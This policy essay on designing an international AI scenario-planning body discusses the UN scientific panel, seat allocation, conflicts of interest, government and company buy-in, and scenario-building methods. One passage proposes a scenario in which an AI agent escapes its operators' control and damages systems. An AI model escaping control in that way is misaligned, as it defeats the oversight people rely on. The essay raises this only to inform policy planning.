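No existing body quite fits this description. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*, and companies from the two countries build almost all the leading general-purpose models. A body of just these two countries could in theory see nearly all the important developments in frontier AI. But the other 191 UN members might well ignore it, and either government could end it suddenly.

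In 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to link their national AI safety institutes in a network. Pouget and colleagues rated it strong for robustness, because friendly countries seldom fall out, but weak for inclusiveness. In July 2026, 29 countries including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan founded an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In September the leaders of Finland and Norway persuaded 22 countries to declare that AI must stay under human control. The first group consists mostly of American allies, the second formed around China, and the third has no AI superpower leading it. A scenario body inside any of them could work quickly, but outsiders would see its scenarios as that group's view of the future.

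### Why one body may not be enough

Pouget and colleagues concluded from their workshop that no single institution can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict. Governments accept findings more readily if they helped write them, but adding participants slows the work and makes its purpose less clear. A narrow report on advanced AI would disappoint countries that care more about economic opportunity, while a broad one would give members more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous, but it excludes the most recent evidence about the strongest systems, which companies hold and no one has peer-reviewed.

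They proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad process over several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Another host would publish a yearly report on advanced AI under the editorial control of independent scientists. The two would exchange staff, observers and findings, but neither would wait for the other. They warned against a purely scientific process under the UN, which they thought might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

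Member states then created almost exactly that. So far the warning about dilution looks wrong. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, complained of the opposite in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They asked why the panel had put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems, and noted that this order matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. The warning about legitimacy is harder to judge after one preliminary report.

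The argument for dividing the work is stronger for scenarios than for science. Pouget and colleagues list scenarios among the areas that governments could most easily politicise if they took part in drafting, since nobody can check a story about 2035 against the data. That favours independent authors for exploratory scenarios. But the proposed body would also help governments decide which futures to seek, and independent experts have no special authority on that question. A small independent team could write the exploratory scenarios, and a forum of states could then debate which futures it wants. Part of this structure already exists, since the UN panel presents its reports to a separate yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

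The weak point is the handover of scenarios from the independent team to the forum. If the team has no obligations to the forum, governments may ignore its work, as they have often done with Antarctic science. If the forum can send scenarios back for changes, governments will eventually send back the embarrassing ones. A fair compromise would let governments suggest questions before the writing starts and publish objections afterwards, but not amend the scenarios.

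### Rigour against legitimacy

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written during the UN negotiations, gives a more detailed plan for balancing experts and governments. The first draft resolution, dated 19 March 2025, had one committee of 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly to serve in a personal capacity and another of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the 40 advisers with 40 member states, so that governments would have an open and limited role instead of an informal one.

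In their design, this council of states serves for three years. Each region has three or four reserved seats and the Assembly elects states to the rest, with an understanding that the leading AI countries always have a seat. The council approves the Secretary-General's choice of 15 to 20 experts, who may have no current ties to industry or government. The experts write the yearly report and oversee four working groups of 15 to 20 people each, on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for development. Each group publishes every six months and reports all credible positions, including conflicting ones.

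Any state can add a dissenting footnote to the yearly report, but the council needs a two-thirds majority, or 27 of 40 states, to change the experts' wording or adopt the report. One government therefore can't block a sentence. In the IPCC it can, because 195 governments approve the summary line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years.

The threshold protects the text from a small group of states, but it also lets any 14 states stop publication by withholding their votes. One unflattering chapter about authoritarian governments could probably lead 14 of the council's 40 members to oppose a whole scenario set. Morse and colleagues partly address this by letting the working groups publish preliminary drafts on their own authority, so a blocked yearly report would not silence the experts. For scenarios, a safer rule would be to publish unless two-thirds of the council votes to send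 the set back.

Member states rejected most of the plan. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The result was one committee of 40 individuals, with no council of states or fixed working groups. The richer countries had a legitimate concern for the panel's scientific credibility, but they also had an interest in keeping out governments they could not outvote in the Assembly, so the dispute was partly about power.

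Tucker and colleagues found that the lack of an agreed procedure had weakened the preliminary report itself. The panel is supposed to document disagreement, but its members presented a broad consensus with only a note that "no member endorses every point", so outsiders cannot tell who disagreed or about what. A scenario team could avoid this by giving a minority view its own scenario, provided its rules say how many members must support one for it to be included. Five out of 40 seems reasonable, since a lower number would let any small group add its preferred scenario and a much higher one would exclude unpopular warnings.

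### Dividing forty seats

Suppose the founder settles on 40 members, as the UN did. The founder could divide the seats equally among the UN's five regional groups of member states, or allocate them according to population or each country's share of frontier AI development, for which computing power is a rough stand-in.

The first rule gives every region eight seats. The second allots seats by population, with one seat for roughly every 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. The Asia-Pacific group has about 4.7 billion people, Africa 1.55 billion, Western Europe and Others (which here includes the United States) 950 million, Latin America and the Caribbean 670 million, and Eastern Europe 330 million. The third rule gives the United States 30 seats for its 75 percent share and China six for its 15 percent share, which leaves four for everyone else. The last column shows the UN panel's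 members counted by nationality, from the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

| UN regional group | Equal regions | Population | AI computing power | UN panel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 7 | 0 to 4 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 8 | 23 | 6 to 10 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 8 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 | 3 | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| Western Europe and Others | 8 | 5 | 30 to 34 | 15 |

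Giving every region the same number of seats favors Latin America and Eastern Europe, which would get four times as many seats as it would by population. Allocating seats by population would give the Asia-Pacific group a majority, with about seven seats each for India and China. Allocating them by computing power would give the United States enough votes to pass anything, even under a two-thirds rule. Africa would do almost equally well under the first two rules but could get no seats under the third.

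The UN panel does not follow any of these rules. Western countries have 15 seats, nearly twice their equal share and three times their share by population, as expected when expertise in AI is the main criterion and most of the famous laboratories are in rich countries. But the limit of two members per nationality leaves the United States and China with two each, the same as Germany. The limit would also badly distort the population rule, since India and China would lose about ten seats between them, and it would make the computing rule impossible.

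Nationality is a weak guide to where members work, though. Only two members are American, but eight hold posts at American universities, including those from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Four of the eight African members have professorships in Europe or North America. They may know their home countries very well, but a founder who wants to hear how AI looks from Ouagadougou or Lagos should consider where members work as well as their nationality.

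A mixed rule would be better for a scenario body than any pure one. It could guarantee four seats to each region, keep the limit of two per nationality, and fill the other 20 places by expertise. The UN panel would meet this rule if it had one more member from Eastern Europe. Frontier countries would get no bonus seats, because the body needs information from them and can get it by having their companies and safety institutes brief the authors.

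The new body would need to define expertise more broadly than the UN does. The UN panel includes one former physician and a researcher who works on bioinformatics, but nobody whose official biography places them in neuroscience or genetics. Because the new body's mandate would cover cognitive enhancement where it meets AI, perhaps six of its 20 expert places should go to people from neuroscience, genetics and medical regulation.

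### Do strong states want permanent seats?

In the Emerj essay on goals for strong AI, Faggella predicts that countries with powerful technology will want some kind of permanent membership, like that of the Security Council's five permanent members, and that weaker countries will argue against it. He also expects both sides to form alliances with countries that share their aims.

The last prediction has held up well. The 134 developing countries negotiated as a bloc, the richer countries opposed them together, and the Shanghai organisation and the Finnish-Norwegian declaration followed in 2026. The prediction about permanent seats has not come true at the UN. No country has a permanent place on the panel. Of the two AI superpowers, China accepted the same limit as every other country, and the United States declined to endorse the result. The main argument was over whether governments should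 have any influence, with the weaker countries asking for more and the stronger ones wanting less.

This is poor evidence against Faggella, because he was describing a council with the power to steer research. Members of the UN panel are scientists who may not take instructions, and their report binds nobody, so foreign ministries have little reason to fight for seats. His view seems more accurate for international bodies with real powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reserves places on its 35-member board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Even Morse and colleagues, whose proposed council of states would only have a say over an advisory report, want it always to include the leading AI countries.

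Faggella's account of seats leaves out that a powerful state can build its own organisation. China hosts the new one in Shanghai, so it has little need for a permanent seat elsewhere. The founder of an advisory body has more to fear from powerful states losing interest than from their dominating it. If Washington and Beijing stop caring who sits on it, they have probably stopped reading its work.

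### Company staff and conflicts of interest

Oweke points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, which the member list shows are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The panel also includes a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian bank, and a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. At least six members, or 15 percent, therefore have a direct stake in the industry they assess.

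AI company employees know things nobody else does, and a team without them might write scenarios that insiders could see were two years out of date. But it is hard to believe that employees are speaking in a personal capacity when the subject is their employer. In September 2026 Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, was asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa, who works for no AI company, made a similar point at the same event, so Barral may well have been giving her own view. But listeners can't tell, and a scenario body with members from AI companies would face the same doubt every time it left out a frightening future.

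The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so once appointed. These disclosures are not made public. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in or around the preliminary report. The report lists the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture.

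Other institutions handle conflicts of interest in several ways. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC members file confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. Tucker and colleagues prefer full publication, a committee that can require a member to step aside, and a pooled fund so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

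Morse and colleagues would go further and bar current company employees from the main committee, along with anyone who earns significant consulting fees from a company or government. The bar would not cover former employees. Up to three people with industry ties could join each working group, and a separate industry council would meet the experts at least three times a year and see drafts.

A similar rule would suit a scenario body, where an author can favour a company just by choosing what goes wrong and who fixes it. Company staff should brief the authors, check technical details and publish objections under their own names, but they should not vote on which scenarios go into the set. The founder would lose some good people under this rule, perhaps including one or two of the UN panel's most useful members. People who recently left these companies could fill part of the gap, if there were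 a waiting period of about a year for those who still hold shares.

### Terms of office

All 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Unless the General Assembly reappoints some of them, everyone who remembers how the panel made its choices will leave on the same day. This would hurt a scenario body more than a panel that reviews research, because a standing set of scenarios is useful partly for comparing one version with the next, and new authors are tempted to start again.

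Morse and colleagues suggest renewable two-year terms. They expect some experts to leave early because of the workload, so they propose pairing each working group with an institution that can preserve its experience, as the British institute has done for the International AI Safety Report. Two years is sensible in a field that changes this fast, but experts who hope for renewal may avoid offending whoever decides on it.

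A single three-year term, with a third of the members leaving each year, avoids both problems. With 40 seats, 13 or 14 new people would join each year, enough to bring in someone who understands the latest systems while two-thirds of the members stay on. The first members would draw lots for terms of one, two or three years. The chair needs a separate term limit, because Bengio's role in both existing assessments shows how quickly a small field comes to depend on one trusted person.

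## Winning the support of governments, companies and other elites

The UN's scientific panel on AI has wide support among governments, but the United States, whose companies build most of the strongest systems, objected to its creation. A founder should therefore distinguish legitimacy from buy-in. A body has legitimacy when the people its work affects accept its right to do that work. It has buy-in when powerful actors are willing to take part, share information and use the results. Buy-in has to come from elites, meaning the heads of government, senior officials, company leaders, funders and leading scientists with unusual influence over the outcome.

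### Where legitimacy comes from

Political scientists trace legitimacy to fair participation, fair procedure and good results. Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people may accept a decision, that they had a part in it or that it serves them well. Vivien Schmidt later added fair procedure, which depends on whether officials follow their own rules, work in the open and listen to the people affected.

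An international body can have broad representation, clear rules or practical results and lack the other two. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva gives each of its 65 member states an equal voice and a veto, and it has not produced a treaty since 1996. The writers of the International AI Safety Report work under clear rules, but Britain drew up those rules alone and most poor countries had no part in them. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and regulators from 12 mostly rich countries, agreed rules on bank capital. More than 100 countries eventually adopted them, although nearly all of those countries had no seat on the committee.

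Buy-in doesn't depend on legitimacy. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has about 40 members, yet some 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Many did so because banks avoid doing business with countries on its blacklist. An advisory scenario-planning body would have no such threat.

The body would need to bring in countries that have been left out of major efforts to govern AI. A UN advisory group found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, had no part in any of seven major initiatives on governing AI (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Because nobody will know for years whether a scenario about 2035 was useful, the body would at first have to earn acceptance through who takes part and how it works.

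### What governments do to a climate summary

The IPCC has gone further than any other scientific body in using procedure to win over governments. Its main reports go through these steps:

1. Government delegates agree on the outline before anyone starts writing.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
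3. The authors assess published research and write a long report. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second.
4. The authors write a short summary for policymakers, and governments send in written comments on it.
5. Delegates meet the authors, usually for a week or two, and go through the summary on a screen, one sentence at a time. A sentence passes when no government objects any longer.
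6. The delegates accept the long report as a whole, without going through its wording.

In the fifth step, the authors can refuse any wording that the long report doesn't support, which makes it hard for delegates to add false claims. Delegates can still remove true ones. In Berlin in 2014, governments took out charts that grouped countries' emissions by income level, which several governments thought would hurt their position in the climate negotiations. Robert Stavins, one of the authors, wrote afterwards that the result should probably be called a summary *by* policymakers. The charts stayed in the long report, which far fewer people read.

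In return, governments find the text very hard to disown, because a minister can't easily call a sentence wrong after the ministry's delegate has agreed to it. Pouget and colleagues add that the negotiation is valuable in itself, because the same officials meet again in other forums and already know the evidence and one another.

Governments can still decline to act on what they have approved, and later governments are even less bound by that approval. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the same report. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

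The procedure is slow and may also reduce accuracy. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Such accusations are hard to prove because outsiders seldom know what the authors would have written without the governments' involvement.

The climate procedure would probably work worse for scenarios. Climate authors can defend a sentence about sea level by pointing to the chapter behind it, but a scenario has no such chapter. The authors' veto, which makes the procedure tolerable for climate reports, would therefore give scenario authors very little protection.

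### Leaving scientists in control

The International AI Safety Report can appear every year because its chair controls the text. But this also gives governments less of a stake in it, since a minister who dislikes a finding can say it is the writers' view.

The UN panel also works without government editors, but its members softened the text anyway. At a press conference in July 2026, the co-chair Maria Ressa called the preliminary report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the UN transcript. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre and away from the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings took the most negotiation. The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, so lack of time probably played a part too.

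At the same press conference, a journalist from the news agency AFP raised a good objection to the panel's refusal to make recommendations. She said climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem and it hadn't worked. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, answered that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, as he thought had happened to some extent with the IPCC's summaries. He left it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to work out what to do. His answer explains why the panel should stay out of policy, but it gives governments no reason to use the panel's findings.

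In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that "we can no longer say we did not know", which is a modest reason to support an international body of this kind. A founder could ask governments for a little more. British law obliges ministers to respond to the yearly progress reports of the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body. States that joined a scenario body could similarly promise to publish a response to each new set of scenarios within, say, six months, and to explain which scenarios their plans would fail in. Ministers could still write evasive answers, but some official would have to read the scenarios, and journalists could quote the responses.

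### How Washington and Beijing have reacted

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to AP (2026), she also complained that the selection had not been transparent, and said that her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Two American professors serve on the panel despite their government's opposition.

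Some of these objections concern the UN's procedures, and a new body could meet them, for instance by publishing its reasons for choosing each member. Britain, which supported the panel, similarly urged its members to publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. But the objection that AI is none of the UN's business would apply to any UN body.

The American position hardened in September. On the 23rd the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance, and told other countries to make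 their own laws. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that he wanted cooperation to centre on sharing best practices. A body that only writes scenarios would be acceptable to him on paper, but the United States voted against the UN panel even though it has no regulatory powers either.

Six days later President Trump presented the approach he preferred, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). It is a one-page voluntary agreement with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor and have an independent board committee receive the reports. NDTV Profit's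 *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the text contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

The signatories of the Accord disagreed about what it meant. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). NDTV Profit reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord therefore has the support of the most important companies, but nobody outside the United States had any say in it.

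China wants nearly the reverse. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the Chinese representative asked it to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and called for open-source cooperation and legal regulation of technology companies, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Mills describes the "Xiong'an Vision", a Chinese document of October 2026 that advocates UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation for developing countries. China's principles match its interests here, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models.

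The first Chinese reactions to the panel's work were warm. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the members for putting poorer countries at the centre of governance and recognising the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. It also noted that a few rich countries and foundations still fund most bodies meant to serve poorer countries.

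In November the wider consensus around the panel began to weaken. Russia introduced a draft resolution on supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue, and a General Assembly committee approved it by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted in favour, as the Russian news site 72news.ru reported in *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the full Assembly is due to vote in December. The EU, Britain and Japan, which had supported the panel, opposed the draft. The EU complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada described its objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the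 next Dialogue.

The fall from 117 to 79 suggests that the sponsor of a text can matter as much as its content, though it doesn't measure a loss of faith in the panel, because the two votes were about different things. Spain and Costa Rica, one richer country and one developing country, steered the original resolution through the Assembly. A founder would benefit from finding a similar pair and keeping the great powers off the list of sponsors.

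A UN host would please Beijing and put off Washington, and a host among America's allies would do the opposite. The best starting point may be a subject the two governments already discuss. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reported a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI at the White House on 24 September, where Xi said that both countries had a duty to keep it under human control. A first scenario in which an AI agent escapes its operators' control and damages systems in both countries would embarrass neither government more than the other. It would also have a precedent in July's break-in at Hugging Face.

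### What companies know that others don't

AI companies test their models for months before anyone outside can use them, and some models never reach the public. At the July press conference, Bengio said that companies were already using internal versions to write most of the code for the next generation. Ressa said that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else gets only what the developers choose to share. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025, so universities can't fill the gap by studying their own models.

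According to METR, the length of software task that AI can complete doubled roughly every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. By a rough calculation, at that pace a body using six-month-old evidence would build its scenarios around systems that can complete tasks only about a quarter as long as current systems can. The UN panel did well to publish on 1 July with figures that ran to May, but those figures covered public models, and internal models were further ahead.

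The heads of the leading companies have said they want to share more. At the Security Council meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities, fast systems for reporting incidents, and secure channels for telling governments and technical experts about vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the strongest models for themselves. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

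Executives risk little by saying such things, but their lawyers may worry that an admission will be used in a lawsuit, and their commercial teams may worry that rivals will learn how far ahead or behind the company is. Pouget and colleagues warn that competition and legal concerns could also bias the data that companies do share. A company may want to look more advanced than it is when raising money, or safer than it is when facing regulation.

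### What could make companies share

Other industries have found ways to address these fears. American pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator and removes names before anyone else reads the reports. The regulator normally waives penalties for accidental breaches that a pilot reports within ten days. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute whose inspectors grade each plant in confidence. Their insurer considers the grades when setting premiums, so operators with good grades pay less.

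A scenario body can't waive penalties or set premiums, so it has to ask companies for little and give them something useful in return. It could send each company the same short questionnaire every three months. The questions might cover the longest task the company's best internal model can do, how far that model is ahead of the company's public one, how much research the company leaves to AI, and which serious incidents occurred. The staff would publish only combined answers and tell each company how it compared with the group. Companies would probably value this comparison, because they know little about one another's unreleased systems.

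The weakness of this plan is that there are so few companies. If six reply and the staff publish the average, each company can subtract its own answer and learn a good deal about the others. Publishing the median would reveal less, and waiting a few months would reveal less still, but the results would then be somewhat out of date, which is the problem the questionnaire was meant to solve. The staff would probably have to brief the scenario writers immediately and the public later.

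The auditors that the Accord requires could become a better source than the companies themselves, because they should see the internal evidence and will presumably have some reputation to protect. If member governments persuaded the companies to let auditors pass a short summary to the scenario writers, the body would get independently checked information. The Accord does not provide for this, and the companies would have to agree. They may be more willing to do so for a body that writes about the industry as a whole than for one that grades individual companies, as regulators and journalists do.

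Governments could also make sharing compulsory, and the Accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But laws are slow to pass and the administration favours self-regulation, so a founder should plan for several years of voluntary sharing and publish the name of every company that declines to answer.

### Do scenarios change powerful people's minds?

Advocates of scenario planning often cite the Mont Fleur exercise, held in South Africa in 1991 and 1992, before the country's first democratic election. Academics at the University of the Western Cape brought together 22 people from the African National Congress and other political groups, trade unions, business and universities. Adam Kahane, then working on scenarios for Shell, led the discussions at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch.

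The group started with about 30 stories and cut them to four. In "Ostrich", the white government refuses to negotiate a real settlement. In "Lame Duck", a weak transitional government drags on and investors stay away. In "Icarus", a popular new government spends far beyond its means and the economy crashes. In "Flight of the Flamingos", the economy grows slowly and everyone benefits. The team published the stories in a newspaper supplement and presented them to political parties and companies.

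Two Mont Fleur participants later held the country's most powerful economic posts, Trevor Manuel as finance minister and Tito Mboweni as governor of the central bank. The ANC government avoided the Icarus path and adopted a tight budget plan in 1996. Manuel said years later that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to that policy, but that he had carried the scenarios in his head ever since.

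The exercise shows that people from opposing camps can write shared stories about the future and remember them afterwards. It is weak evidence that the stories changed policy. The organisers chose people who were likely to gain power, so it is not surprising that some did. The Soviet economic model had just collapsed, foreign investors and lenders were urging restraint, and the South African currency fell sharply in 1996. Any of these might have produced the same budget without the workshops. Much of the evidence for the exercise's influence also comes from the recollections of Kahane and the participants, who had reason to think well of it.

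In South Africa, neither the white government nor the ANC could rule without the other's consent, so both had good reason to talk. But the leaders in Washington, Beijing and the AI companies may each believe they can win alone.

The scenario *AI 2027* reached the top of a government much faster. A small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published the month-by-month story of an AI race between the United States and China in April 2025. Seven weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Claims that other senior officials have read it are harder to confirm. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

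Vance's remark shows that a scenario with no official mandate or government backing can reach a very powerful reader, so a founder shouldn't assume that a body needs legitimacy before it can get attention. The remark is much weaker evidence that the scenario persuaded anyone. In one of the story's two endings the race goes on and AI kills nearly everyone, but the administration's AI plan of July 2025 still presented AI as a race to be won. At the UN in September 2026, Trump promised that America would keep its lead and mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". Because the story puts China only months behind, officials could even have read it as a reason to race, which is the opposite of the lesson most safety researchers would want them to draw.

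Writing a scenario with opponents probably changes people more than reading one, and simulation games may too, but writing one takes months that busy leaders rarely have. A body could invite their deputies and advisers instead, much as Mont Fleur recruited people before they held office. The body should also ask participants what they expect and which policies they favour, both before the exercise and a year later, and put the same questions to similar officials who did not take part. Neither Mont Fleur nor *AI 2027* had such a comparison, so people can still argue about what they achieved.

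### Keeping elites close without being captured

Every method of winning elite support gives elites leverage over the body. Companies that supply the best evidence can threaten to withdraw it. A government that pays most of the budget can influence the body without making threats. Scenario writers who meet the same executives every month may also come to share their views on which futures are realistic, even if no one pressures them.

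Mont Fleur drew this criticism too. Left-wing critics such as the political economist Patrick Bond saw exercises of this kind as a way for elites to settle South Africa's economic course among themselves. The Icarus scenario presented heavy social spending as unsustainable, but the poor South Africans who would have gained from that spending did not take part in the exercise. The critics may be wrong about the economics, but their point about who was missing matters for anyone founding a new body. AI executives and ministers writing scenarios together could easily leave out a future in which voters stop the technology.

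States can also capture a body. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because the Russian member of the UN panel reportedly has close links with state institutions, including a management post at a large state-owned bank. Serving in a personal capacity gives little protection against this if a member's career depends on the government.

The last section recommended keeping current company staff out of the final vote on scenarios. Morse and colleagues propose a further safeguard, a civil society council to balance the industry council. Each council would comment on drafts and could add footnotes to the final report if its members agreed unanimously. A simple majority would be better, because under a unanimity rule one member could block an objection that all the others supported. Campaign groups would still have less money and far less inside information than the companies, so their council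 could challenge a scenario's values more easily than its facts.

The scenario writers can limit the companies' influence by drafting each set of scenarios twice. They would write the first version from public evidence alone, revise it after confidential briefings, and publish a list of the changes with the type of source behind each one. Readers could then see whether the briefings had always pushed the scenarios in a direction that suited the companies. The list would reveal little about what the companies had left out, though, and a company that disliked it could stop briefing. The body therefore needs at least two independent routes to the same information, such as auditors and government safety institutes, so that losing one does not cut it off.

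## Building the scenarios

Authors with good information still have to turn it into a few futures that officials can use. British officials, the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations have all published how they did this for AI. Together their methods give a founder eight steps:

1. Fix the question and the end date.
2. List the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer.
3. Pick the critical uncertainties from that list.
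4. Combine the possible outcomes of those uncertainties.
5. Drop the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Write an account of each future that remains.
7. Attach numbers to the accounts.
8. Send the drafts to outside experts, and rewrite.

### From a question to a handful of futures

The question a scenario exercise starts with determines what its scenarios leave out. Hobbs and colleagues asked how capable AI could be by 2030, so their scenarios barely cover who would own it or which countries would quarrel over it. The Government Office for Science asked what AI could mean for Britain by 2030 if the government did nothing new. An international body would need a different question, perhaps "How could AI, and the human enhancement it encourages, change relations between countries and the lives of ordinary people by 2036?"

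The Centre for Future Generations has published the fullest account of choosing uncertainties. Its staff listed 25 forces that could change major decisions, such as where investors put billions or what an international agreement would contain. They cut the list to nine by removing forces that mostly act through others or result from them. They dropped public backlash because it would matter mainly by slowing AI development or producing a treaty, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

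This avoids counting the same thing twice, but it can remove what users care about most. British officials had treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI. In 2026, after comments from reviewers, they made job losses a separate uncertainty, because AI can spread widely while either helping workers or replacing them. An international body should probably do the same, since labour and finance ministries will want to see jobs in the scenarios.

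The think tank's staff also defined each uncertainty as a precise yes-or-no question. AI research counts as automated if AI could speed up the whole process at least threefold. A safety agreement counts only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China.

Scenario writers next combine the outcomes. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. British officials started with this number in 2023, when their five uncertainties were capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They tested each outcome against every other one and rejected 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and chose the five they thought most diverse and informative.

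Nine yes-or-no uncertainties give 512 combinations, too many for anyone to read. The Centre for Future Generations lists four kinds that its staff excluded:

- a US-China arms race without automated AI research;
- unsolved alignment without automated AI research, because weaker AI would make the problem less pressing;
- a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else while the United States leads China by less than a year, unless there is an international safety agreement;
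- one of the two pairings of powerful open models, which anyone can download, with strong or weak guardrails against misuse. (The written explanation and the notation disagree about which pairing, but either choice removes a quarter of the combinations.)

These rules remove 59 percent of the 512 possible combinations, leaving 210. Rivalry, alignment and automated research can combine in eight ways, of which five survive. Seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement survive, as do three of the four for open models and guardrails. The rules don't restrict the ninth uncertainty, whether AI agents become economically useful, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The staff then grouped these combinations into about ten storylines, using their judgement of what mattered.

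The rule about arms races is also doubtful. The staff assumed that governments would not treat AI as a national security priority until it had begun to speed up its own development. But governments can race towards something they only expect, and a race that began too early would be well worth a scenario. Readers can spot this problem because the think tank published its exclusions. An international body should do the same, so that a government whose favourite or most feared future is missing can challenge a particular rule instead of alleging bias.

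If the body added a sixth uncertainty to the British five, whether many people seek enhancement to keep up with machines, the number of combinations would double to 64. One sensible rule would exclude widespread enhancement of this kind when AI progress is slow, since people would have less to keep up with. That would remove a quarter of the combinations and leave 48. The body would still have to decide whether an army's fear of future machines could be enough to start widespread enhancement even when AI progress is slow.

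### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD published its scenarios in February 2026 as a baseline for analysing AI's future effects. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed what might limit or speed up progress, including computing power, data, better algorithms and AI's own help with research. They based four scenarios on this review rather than on combinations of uncertainties. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves.

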